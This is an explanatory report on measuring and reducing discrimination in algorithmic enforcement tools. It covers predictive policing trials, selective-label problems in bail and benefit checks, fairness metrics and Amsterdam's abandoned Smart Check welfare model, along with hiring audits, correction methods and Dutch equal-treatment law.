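Simulations can't show what officers do with a map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. On randomly chosen days an algorithm had drawn the boxes, and on the others a police analyst had. Officers didn't know which kind of map they had. The algorithm was an early version of the one from PredPol, a company that Brantingham and Mohler founded. It used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

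The table shows total arrests in the three divisions. The researchers scaled the algorithm's figures for one division to allow for its smaller number of days.

| Arrests | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions: Black people | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Whole divisions: Latino people | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| Whole divisions: white people | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |
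| Inside the boxes: Black people | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Inside the boxes: Latino people | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| Inside the boxes: white people | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

Across the divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same with either map (p = 0.70), and the total number of arrests did not rise. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the change in their ethnic mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The researchers attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since the number of arrests per reported crime was similar or lower.

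That second result is less reassuring than the first. Black people's share of arrests inside the boxes rose by seven percentage points, and the numbers are too small to tell whether that was chance. Even if the racial mix of arrests did not change, police arrested more than twice as many Black people in the places the algorithm picked. The trial also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and it could not show whether the arrests resulting from analysts' maps were fair.

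The benefit to weigh against this is uncertain. Recorded crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the trial was not precise enough to establish that the algorithm did better. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised trial of another predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

### Why the results differ

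The three studies seem to contradict one another, but they tested different loops against different standards.

| | Oakland urn | Baltimore simulation | Los Angeles trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records come from | Drug offences that patrols find, with or without public reports | Crimes that patrols find, with or without public reports | Burglaries and thefts, mostly reported by victims |
| Standard of comparison | Estimated drug use | Crimes in the police database | Analysts' maps |
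| Duration | 1,000 days | 300 days | 167 to 239 days per division |

The source of the records probably matters most. In Los Angeles, arrests did not feed back into the algorithm, so the loop in the urn model could hardly start. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a tool uses arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue. Their trial also could not detect a slow loop, because the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps alternated from day to day and drew on the same growing police files. If the algorithm had gradually distorted those files, the analysts' maps would have been affected too.

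In Baltimore, extra officers bring diminishing returns. Sending a second officer to a neighbourhood raises the chance of detecting a crime from 50% to 75%, whereas in the urn, doubling the patrols doubles the crimes found. Real crime patterns also shift during the year, which can draw patrols elsewhere. Both features slow or interrupt the concentration of patrols.

Feedback seems able to create hot spots where none existed. According to the Baltimore researchers, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on crimes scattered at random and saw hot spots form within 48 days. None formed when they removed the feedback. The simulated police could cover only ten places at a time, which forces some concentration, but a developer can run the same comparison on a city's own data before launch. If patrols concentrate only with feedback, the tool is producing its own hot spots.

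### Tools that score people

Tools that score people can get stuck in a similar way because of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalises the cycle of scoring people, seeing outcomes only for those above a threshold, and retraining. It calls retraining on the visible cases alone the naive solution.

Suppose 12% of claims are wrong in each of two groups. The tool's first version, trained on skewed records, puts the risk of a wrong claim at 15% for everyone in group A and 4% for everyone in group B. The agency checks anyone above 10%. It finds wrong claims in 12% of group A, so the retrained tool lowers A's score to 12%, which is still above the threshold. The agency checks nobody in group B, so it gets no data to correct the 4%. It will keep checking all of A and none of B, although both groups have the same rate of wrong claims and every score it has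 tested looks about right.

In other decisions, outcomes are missing for the people treated most harshly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come back to court. A bail tool therefore learns only from people whom judges released.

### What New York's bail judges made visible

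In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes in New York City, using data on arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants before trial, and 30% of those released then missed a court date or were rearrested, which the researchers call misconduct.

Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true rate. No such judge exists, but some released 85% or more, so the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Suppose misconduct is 28% among people released by judges who release 70%, 30% for judges who release 80%, and 32% for judges who release 90%. Continuing the line to 100% gives 34%.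 The method works if the trend continues that way and judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release.

With these estimates the researchers could compare Black and white defendants who had the same potential for misconduct. A conventional model, trained on released defendants without using race, gave Black defendants risk scores that were 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 8%. The cause lay in the model's inputs. For each input k, let Γ_k be the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and β_k the weight that the model gives the input. The total gap in scores is

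$$\Delta=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k$$

If Black defendants have on average 0.3 more past convictions than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, convictions account for 1.2 points of the gap between the two groups' average scores. The researchers removed the gap by subtracting the average difference for each input, Γ_k, from each Black defendant's value for that input and retraining the model. The retrained model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

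Correcting for the missing outcomes alone reduced the error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs removed the gap, even when the researchers ignored the detained defendants. A developer who solves the selective-labels problem should therefore not assume that doing so has also removed the discrimination.

Rearrest depends on where police are looking, so "the same potential for misconduct" may not mean the same behaviour. But the results were similar when the model predicted only missed court dates, which makes this less worrying. The method also explicitly uses race to adjust the inputs, and Arnold and colleagues warn that American courts might treat that as discrimination in itself.

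The extrapolation suits bail decisions because judges release most people. A benefit agency that checks 5% of claims would have to extrapolate from 5% to 100%, which would be little better than a guess. For most enforcement tools, the agency has to deliberately collect the missing evidence.

### Random checks and how to weight them

The most direct correction is to check a small share of people at random, whatever their score. In the example with a threshold, a few random checks in group B would soon have shown that 12% of its claims were wrong, not 4%. The American tax study could compare possible audit targets only because the IRS had audited some taxpayers at random.

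Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with a model that detects possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that staff review a mixture of requests that the model rates high-risk and randomly chosen ones, without seeing a risk rating or knowing whether the model picked the case. The random requests let DWP compare the model with chance, and it found the model about three times as effective at identifying risk. Hiding the rating also prevents staff from simply deferring to it. If they did, the model would look right even when it was wrong, and the labels for its next version would be corrupted. But the labels are still staff decisions, so any prejudice that staff themselves bring to a case will remain.

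A small random sample gives only a rough estimate of how often each group's claims are wrong. Suppose the agency in the 20,000-claimant example selects 250 of its 2,500 yearly checks at random, about 125 from each group. If 5% of claims are wrong, it will find about six wrong claims in each group, and each estimated rate will have a margin of error of almost four percentage points. Combining four years of results would halve that margin. The sample would include only about 12 people a year from a group that makes up a twentieth of claimants, so the agency would have to draw extra people from that group at random to learn anything useful.

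Once every person has some chance of a check, the developer can combine the random checks with the targeted ones by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of being checked. Suppose an agency checks half of the claimants with high scores and 2% of the rest:

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 180 |
| Wrong claims found | 100 | 9 |
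| Weight of each case | 2 | 50 |
| Estimated wrong claims | 200 | 450 |

Of the 680 checked claims, 109 are wrong, which gives an unweighted rate of 16%. With weights, the estimate is 650 wrong claims out of 10,000, or 6.5%. Most of them are among people with low scores, which the targeted checks would never have revealed. This is the same calculation as dividing an area's incidents by its share of patrols, and the developer can use the same weights when training the model. The weights also make the estimate noisier. Checkers could easily have found 12 wrong claims among the low scores instead of 9 by chance, which would have raised the estimate by 150.

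Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, set out two conditions for weighting: everyone must have a real chance of being checked, and among people with the same recorded features, whether someone is checked must be unrelated to the outcome. A lottery guarantees both, but old investigation files often fail the second. If Rotterdam's investigators acted on an anonymous tip that was not in the data, for example, the people they checked differed from others with the same recorded features, and weights based on those features cannot correct for that.

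### What can be known without a lottery

An agency that has only old, selected records can still work out how much it doesn't know. In the 20,000-claimant example, each group could contain anything from no undetected wrong claims to nothing but wrong claims among the people the agency never checked:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims found | 100 | 25 |
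| Lowest possible rate | 1% | 0.25% |
| Highest possible rate | 81% | 95.25% |
| Highest rate if unchecked people are no riskier than checked people | 5% | 5% |

The widest ranges are almost useless, but they prove that nobody can tell from the records which group makes more wrong claims. The assumption behind the last row is reasonable if investigators are good at choosing suspicious cases, but not if they choose out of prejudice. Even with that assumption, the ranges overlap. An agency that still says its files prove group A is riskier is relying on a further assumption, which a reviewer can ask it to state.

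Such ranges can also guide the next round of checks. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates them for the most severe outcomes rather than the average, and uses them to compare models and find where collecting more outcomes would improve precision. Here the agency would learn most from checking group B, because 95% of its members have no recorded outcome.

Sometimes a developer can improve a tool without narrowing the range. Liu and colleagues give a test for whether a tool could be the best available under at least some possible values of the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap between their selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and they are still working on applications to real data.

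Comparing groups only among people with known outcomes can give the wrong answer, so developers may fill in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this approach. But if the other model learned from the same selected cases, it can reproduce the imbalance it was meant to correct. Without the missing outcomes, the agency can compare only how often the tool flags each group, which it knows for everyone, and can't reliably measure whether the tool makes more errors for some groups than others.

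### What random checks cost the people checked

Most people picked by lottery have done nothing wrong. If 5% of claims are wrong, 250 random checks will reach about 237 honest claimants. In the 20,000-claimant example, these checks replace targeted ones that were no better than chance, so the total burden on honest people stays the same but falls equally on both groups. The lottery increases that burden when the tool works better than chance. If targeted checks find wrong claims 15% of the time, three times as often as random checks, moving 250 checks to the lottery subjects about 25 more honest people to a check.

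How much that matters depends on the check. For advances that DWP's model flagged and staff then approved, the median payment came one day later than for requests that went through automatically. But half of those claimants waited at least that long, and someone who asks for an advance may have no other money.

A tax audit demands more, and the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), from the office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, describes the fees, time and stress that random audits impose and calls for compensation. In 1995 a congressional budget bill included a tax credit of up to $3,000 for individuals selected for the IRS's random audit programme, and witnesses had also suggested waiving any tax, interest and penalties that the audits uncovered. Waiving penalties might also make people more willing to cooperate, which would improve the labels.

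Random selection would be hard to justify for some checks. A child-protection investigation can frighten a family that nobody has accused of anything, and police generally need grounds for suspicion before they search someone. But a police force can still randomise where officers patrol. If it divides a tenth of its patrol time evenly between areas A and B, each area always gets at least 5% of patrols, so no discovered incident needs a weight above 20. Officers on those patrols would need the same instructions as on any other, because the correction works only if they search people in the same way wherever they patrol.

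## Measuring and reducing unequal errors

Random checks give a developer better labels, but a model trained on those labels will still make mistakes, which may burden one group more than another. Which group seems more burdened can depend on how the developer counts the mistakes. When Amsterdam tested the first version of Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, the model appeared to treat applicants without Dutch nationality worse than Dutch applicants on three common measures, but better on a fourth.

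### Four ways to count the same errors

Smart Check rated each welfare application as worth investigating or not, and officials then judged the same applications. The table scales the percentages in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* to 10,000 applicants in each group.

| Model's rating and officials' judgment | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
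| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positives, TP) | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating (false positives, FP) | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating (false negatives, FN) | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating (true negatives, TN) | 2,261 | 3,928 |

All four measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
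|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The flag rate does not reflect whether a check was justified. The false positive rate covers only people whose applications were in order, and the model flagged 44% of them in the non-Dutch group but 26% in the Dutch group. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, or one minus the hit rate. It was 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones, so someone who looked only at this measure would conclude that the model was too quick to suspect the Dutch. The false positive share is the number of wrongful flags divided by the size of the whole group, including people whom officials did want to investigate.

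The measures also need different data. If officials check everyone the model flags, they can calculate the flag rate, false discovery rate and false positive share without knowing anything about the other applicants. The false positive rate also requires the number of true negatives. Amsterdam counted an unflagged applicant as a true negative when its caseworkers also saw no reason to investigate, so that count is only as reliable as their screening.

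### Why the measures disagree

The two groups had different base rates. Officials judged 5,971 of the 10,000 non-Dutch applications worth investigating, or about 60%, and 4,702 of the Dutch ones, or about 47%. Readers can derive these figures from the published percentages, because dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were in order. That share is 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for the non-Dutch group and 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for the Dutch group.

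Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate among flagged people (also called precision) and d the detection rate, meaning the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags. There are (1 − h)/h false positives for each true positive. True positives make up a share dp of the group, and people whose applications are in order make up 1 − p. The false positive rate is therefore

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-h}{h}\times d$$

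For non-Dutch applicants this gives a false positive rate of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26. If the model had worked equally well for both groups, with the non-Dutch group's hit rate and detection rate, the Dutch false positive rate would still be 26%. The difference in base rates is enough by itself to produce a gap of this size.

So if base rates differ, no model can give both groups the same hit rate, detection rate and false positive rate, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. The formula still allows a developer to reduce bias by two definitions at once, although Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing it by one definition will always increase it by another. For example, if better data let Amsterdam remove half the false positives in each group and keep every true positive, the gap in false positive rates would shrink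 from 18 points to 9, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 points to 4.7. The conflict between definitions is hardest to avoid when a developer shifts errors from one group to another without reducing the total.

All of this assumes that the officials' judgments were correct. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and caseworkers may have been more willing to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. Even a small bias of this kind could change the comparison. Suppose one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants with that label had done nothing to deserve it, the model flagged them as often as the other non-Dutch applicants with the label, and the Dutch labels were all correct. The real false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 40% instead of 33%, and the apparent disadvantage of the Dutch would disappear.

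The conflict between measures came to public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a risk-scoring system used in American courts. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores that COMPAS had given more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years. The system was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but it falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, while white defendants who reoffended had more often been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the system, disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test.

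The formula explains how such a dispute can last. If one group has a higher rate of new charges, a score with the same hit rate and detection rate for both groups will wrongly flag a larger share of that group's law-abiding members. A company can cite the equal hit rates while a defendant cites the unequal false positive rates, and both can be correct. Neither figure shows whether the group offends more, because a new charge depends partly on where police look.

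### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The city finds no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, an AI system, to take over the screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems more often, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

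The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using features such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one official then confirmed that a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

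The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should carry an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measure seemed to be about the model's efficiency. But when base rates differ, equalising the false positive share can leave applicants whose papers are in order with unequal chances of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have counted it as fair. With the base rates above, though, an applicant whose papers were in order would face a 37% chance of a flag if non-Dutch and a 28% chance if Dutch.

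The people the tool would scrutinise objected before the first test results came in. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. The council's criticism led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. After six months the council stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

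That low figure strengthens the council's case. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a tool that caught 60% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of the other applicants would flag 18 people correctly and 97 wrongly. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes that were not fraud, so its own hit rate could be higher. But the council was asking whether the city should screen applicants this way at all, and better test results could not settle that. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

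For the first test, the developers ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

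The city measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which agencies rarely do before launching a tool. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. So the model had not simply copied the visible pattern in the caseworkers' current decisions.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, and they turned to reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. A simple example shows the principle. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them with that label. One standard method chooses weights that make the label equally common in both groups:

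| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the model gains less from using proxies for nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

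The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports also found that it made another disparity worse. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap grew. The city had corrected only for nationality and had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

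Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that equal results for migrants overall would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. A developer who keeps correcting for smaller groups will eventually have too few cases in each group to test on.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city let the model screen nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now had consequences. This pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. City councillors had learned of the plan only in March 2023, after the developers had worked on it for years.

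The disparities returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was barely better at finding applications worth investigating.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The project manager had wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, but the city could not be sure that it didn't discriminate. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

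Stopping was reasonable, because a tool that finds no more than caseworkers do has little benefit to justify its errors. But it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always believed that the existing process discriminated too.

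The public record of the trial also doesn't match the results. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it doesn't mention the reversal.

### What explains the failure

The rise in investigations has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If the training share was 50%, the real share was 7%, and the two sets of people were otherwise alike, a score s corresponds to a real chance r as follows:

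$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}$$

A score of 0.56 then means a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These numbers are rough because the 7% figure is a count of caseworkers' decisions, but they show how badly a threshold can fit when developers carry it over from unrepresentative data. Lighthouse Reports judges that the city could easily have solved this part of the problem by raising the threshold.

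Nobody has explained the reversal. The weights alone can't account for it, because the reweighted model had looked balanced in testing. But they may have overcorrected when the model was used on applicants who differed from the earlier ones. The officials who judged the flagged cases may also have influenced the result, since the pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' own errors had. Chance could have contributed too. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

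To separate these explanations, a city would need both versions of the model and its caseworkers to screen the same applications, and officials to judge the cases without knowing who or what had flagged them. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared on the same applications. When the city reran its analysis, it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, although the overall results were the same.

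### Equal totals can hide unequal treatment

A hiring audit provides firmer evidence for de Zwart's warning about groups within groups. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform for candidates, draw up a shortlist and send it to the employer. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only women and men would have found no problem.

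The shortlists look different once the jobs are separated by pay and hours:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. The gap was also wide among people aged 46 to 55: analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence could reflect real exclusion or a fault in the dataset, but a comparison limited to people in the data would have missed it either way.

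The audit cannot show what caused these gaps. The auditors had no information on candidates' qualifications or experience, a quarter of the records lacked the person's gender, and the platform's owner kept its matching method secret. Galdón-Clavell is also part of Eticas, the firm that developed the study's auditing method and would benefit from more demand for such audits. Still, the calculation is easy to repeat elsewhere. For example, a welfare agency that wrongly flags men and women equally often could check whether flagged women get home visits while flagged men get letters.

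The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the share of all candidates shortlisted fell by half. There is no record of a deliberate correction. Auditors would have reached quite different conclusions about the same agency in 2017 and 2022.

### Other ways to correct a model

Reweighting is one of hundreds of methods that computer scientists have proposed for reducing unequal errors. The main alternatives intervene at a different stage:

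| Correction | When it uses people's group membership | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | During training | Controls errors only indirectly |
| Separate thresholds for each group | At every decision | Treats people with the same score differently |
| Constrained training | During training | Usually some accuracy, and unpredictable side effects |
| Search for an equally accurate model | When comparing models | Many models to train and test, with no guarantee of success |

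Separate thresholds give the most direct control. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 claimants, and the agency checks everyone with at least a 40% chance of a wrong claim:

| Chance of a wrong claim | Group A | Honest people checked in A | Group B | Honest people checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 150 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| About 40% | 300 | 180 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 450 | 240 | 225 | 120 |

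To reduce A's wrongful checks to 120, the agency could raise A's threshold slightly, so that it checks only 100 of the 300 people with about a 40% chance of having made a wrong claim. It would then miss about 80 wrong claims among the other 200, while still checking everyone in B with the same estimated risk. This is hard to defend if the estimates are accurate. But past over-checking may have inflated A's scores, and the agency cannot tell from the scores alone whether it did. If so, these people in A were less risky than the people in B with the same scores, and the higher threshold may be closer to fair treatment.

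The agency could also equalise the numbers by lowering B's threshold until it wrongly checked 240 people there too. This would make the better-treated group worse off without helping anyone in the other group, an outcome known as levelling down. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, warns about it in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

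Constrained training builds the requirement into the model. The computer looks for the settings θ with the smallest prediction error L, but accepts only settings that keep the gap between the groups below a limit ε that the developer chooses:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|\text{FPR}_A(\theta)-\text{FPR}_B(\theta)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

The finished model doesn't need data on which group a person belongs to, but training may produce a model that meets the fairness limit in any way that works. Weerts makes this point about hiring in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in her university's news magazine, Cursor. A developer can require equal selection of men and women, but "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and many are unrelated to the reason for the requirement.

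The last method relies on the fact that many different models can predict a label about equally well. A developer might train 200 versions with different features or settings, keep those whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best, and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. Some of that model's advantage will be due to luck, so the developer has to test it again on new cases. The developer doesn't have to deliberately give up accuracy, but the method can't remove a gap that comes from the labels, because all the accurate models will share it.

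### What the law allows

Dutch law is most likely to forbid separate thresholds. With a few exceptions, decisions covered by equal-treatment law may not explicitly take a protected characteristic into account, as a threshold that depends on someone's ethnicity would. One exception permits preferential treatment of women or of ethnic and cultural minorities if it aims to reduce real disadvantages and is proportionate to that aim. Researchers who studied New York's bail decisions warned that American courts might also object to explicit adjustments.

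Corrections during training are less clear-cut. Weerts considers measures that improve a model's accuracy for a group, or the validity of its data, fairly clearly aimed at preventing discrimination. When a gap between groups reflects existing inequality in society, it is much harder to distinguish preventing discrimination from preferential treatment. The law can also require action. In 2023 the dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm was less accurate for users with dark skin, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the company had to take measures against discrimination.

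The search for an equally accurate model has the strongest legal support. A tool that puts a protected group at a disadvantage must be necessary for its purpose, and it isn't necessary if a reasonable alternative would do less harm. An alternative can be reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. A judge could therefore ask an agency to show that it looked for one.

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. None used the correction methods from the technical literature, and several were reluctant to. Weerts prefers to find the cause of a gap between groups and treat that. If the model predicts poorly for a group, the developer can collect more cases or more informative features for it. If the label is invalid, the developer needs a better one. One interviewee pointed out that looking for the cause can also reveal a problem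 the agency can tackle directly. For example, a tool might select some groups more often because they more often send in the wrong information, and the agency could then explain the rules to them. Amsterdam made the groups' results similar by reweighting, without establishing whether the labels were biased or the difference was real.

### Why a measure cannot prove discrimination

Unequal flag rates or false positive rates can be evidence of indirect discrimination, but they can't establish it on their own. Software can calculate the gap, but someone has to decide what counts as a disadvantage, whose situations are similar enough to compare, and what would justify the difference.

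Weerts writes that being selected for a check is a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, because it exposes the person to the risk of one. A group's higher average risk score can also count as a disadvantage, even when it stays below the threshold for a check. The comparison group depends on the context. To test whether fraud checks on small businesses in one sector discriminate by ethnicity, an auditor should compare the ethnic makeup of the owners checked with that of all owners in the sector, not that of the Dutch population.

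Comparing only people who behaved alike can also hide discrimination. In an example from Weerts's report, a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for a check. Among people who broke no rule, it selects 10% of both, and among those who did break one, it selects 60% of men and 50% of women, so most of the gap seems to disappear. But these figures are possible only if 60% of the men and 25% of the women broke a rule, so the result depends on how violations were recorded. At DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, staff had manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students, and labels from such visits could make an unfair tool look accurate.

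No fixed threshold determines when a gap becomes unlawful. Technical papers often use the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the comparison group's. The rule comes from US employment guidelines and has no legal force in the Netherlands, and even in the United States it isn't enough to prove or disprove discrimination. Statistical significance can't determine whether a gap is unlawful either. With thousands of cases, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant but make little practical difference, while a serious gap in a small group may not reach significance.

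The justification has to cover the tool's purpose, whether it works, whether a less harmful method exists and whether the benefit is worth the disadvantage. Smart Check's pilot version would probably have failed on effectiveness, since it was hardly more reliable than caseworkers at finding problems. Weerts states that an ineffective tool that causes indirect disadvantage is discriminatory and illegal. A complex model is also harder to justify, because the agency may be unable to explain why the part that causes the gap is relevant to the decision.

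Several interviewees thought their organisations left too much of this weighing to developers. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, has made the related criticism that authorities often present data-driven profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether they want it.

The institute that commissioned the report, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, gives practical advice in its *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026). A team with at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist should first describe the disadvantage in plain language, and only then choose a measure. If the statistics leave doubt about a variable, the team should leave it out. If a tool selects a protected group too often without justification, and nobody can find a way to correct this, the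 organisation must not use it.

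## Extra precautions advised for tools used with marginalised groups

The Dutch institute's advice applies to any tool that selects people for checks. Other public bodies advise further precautions when a tool will affect marginalised groups, whose members are more likely to be wrongly flagged and often less able to contest it. British public servants can consult the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, and guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), explains how to assess a tool's effects on people's rights. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, commissioned Mittelstadt's handbook *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), which advises these public anti-discrimination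 bodies on what evidence to demand.

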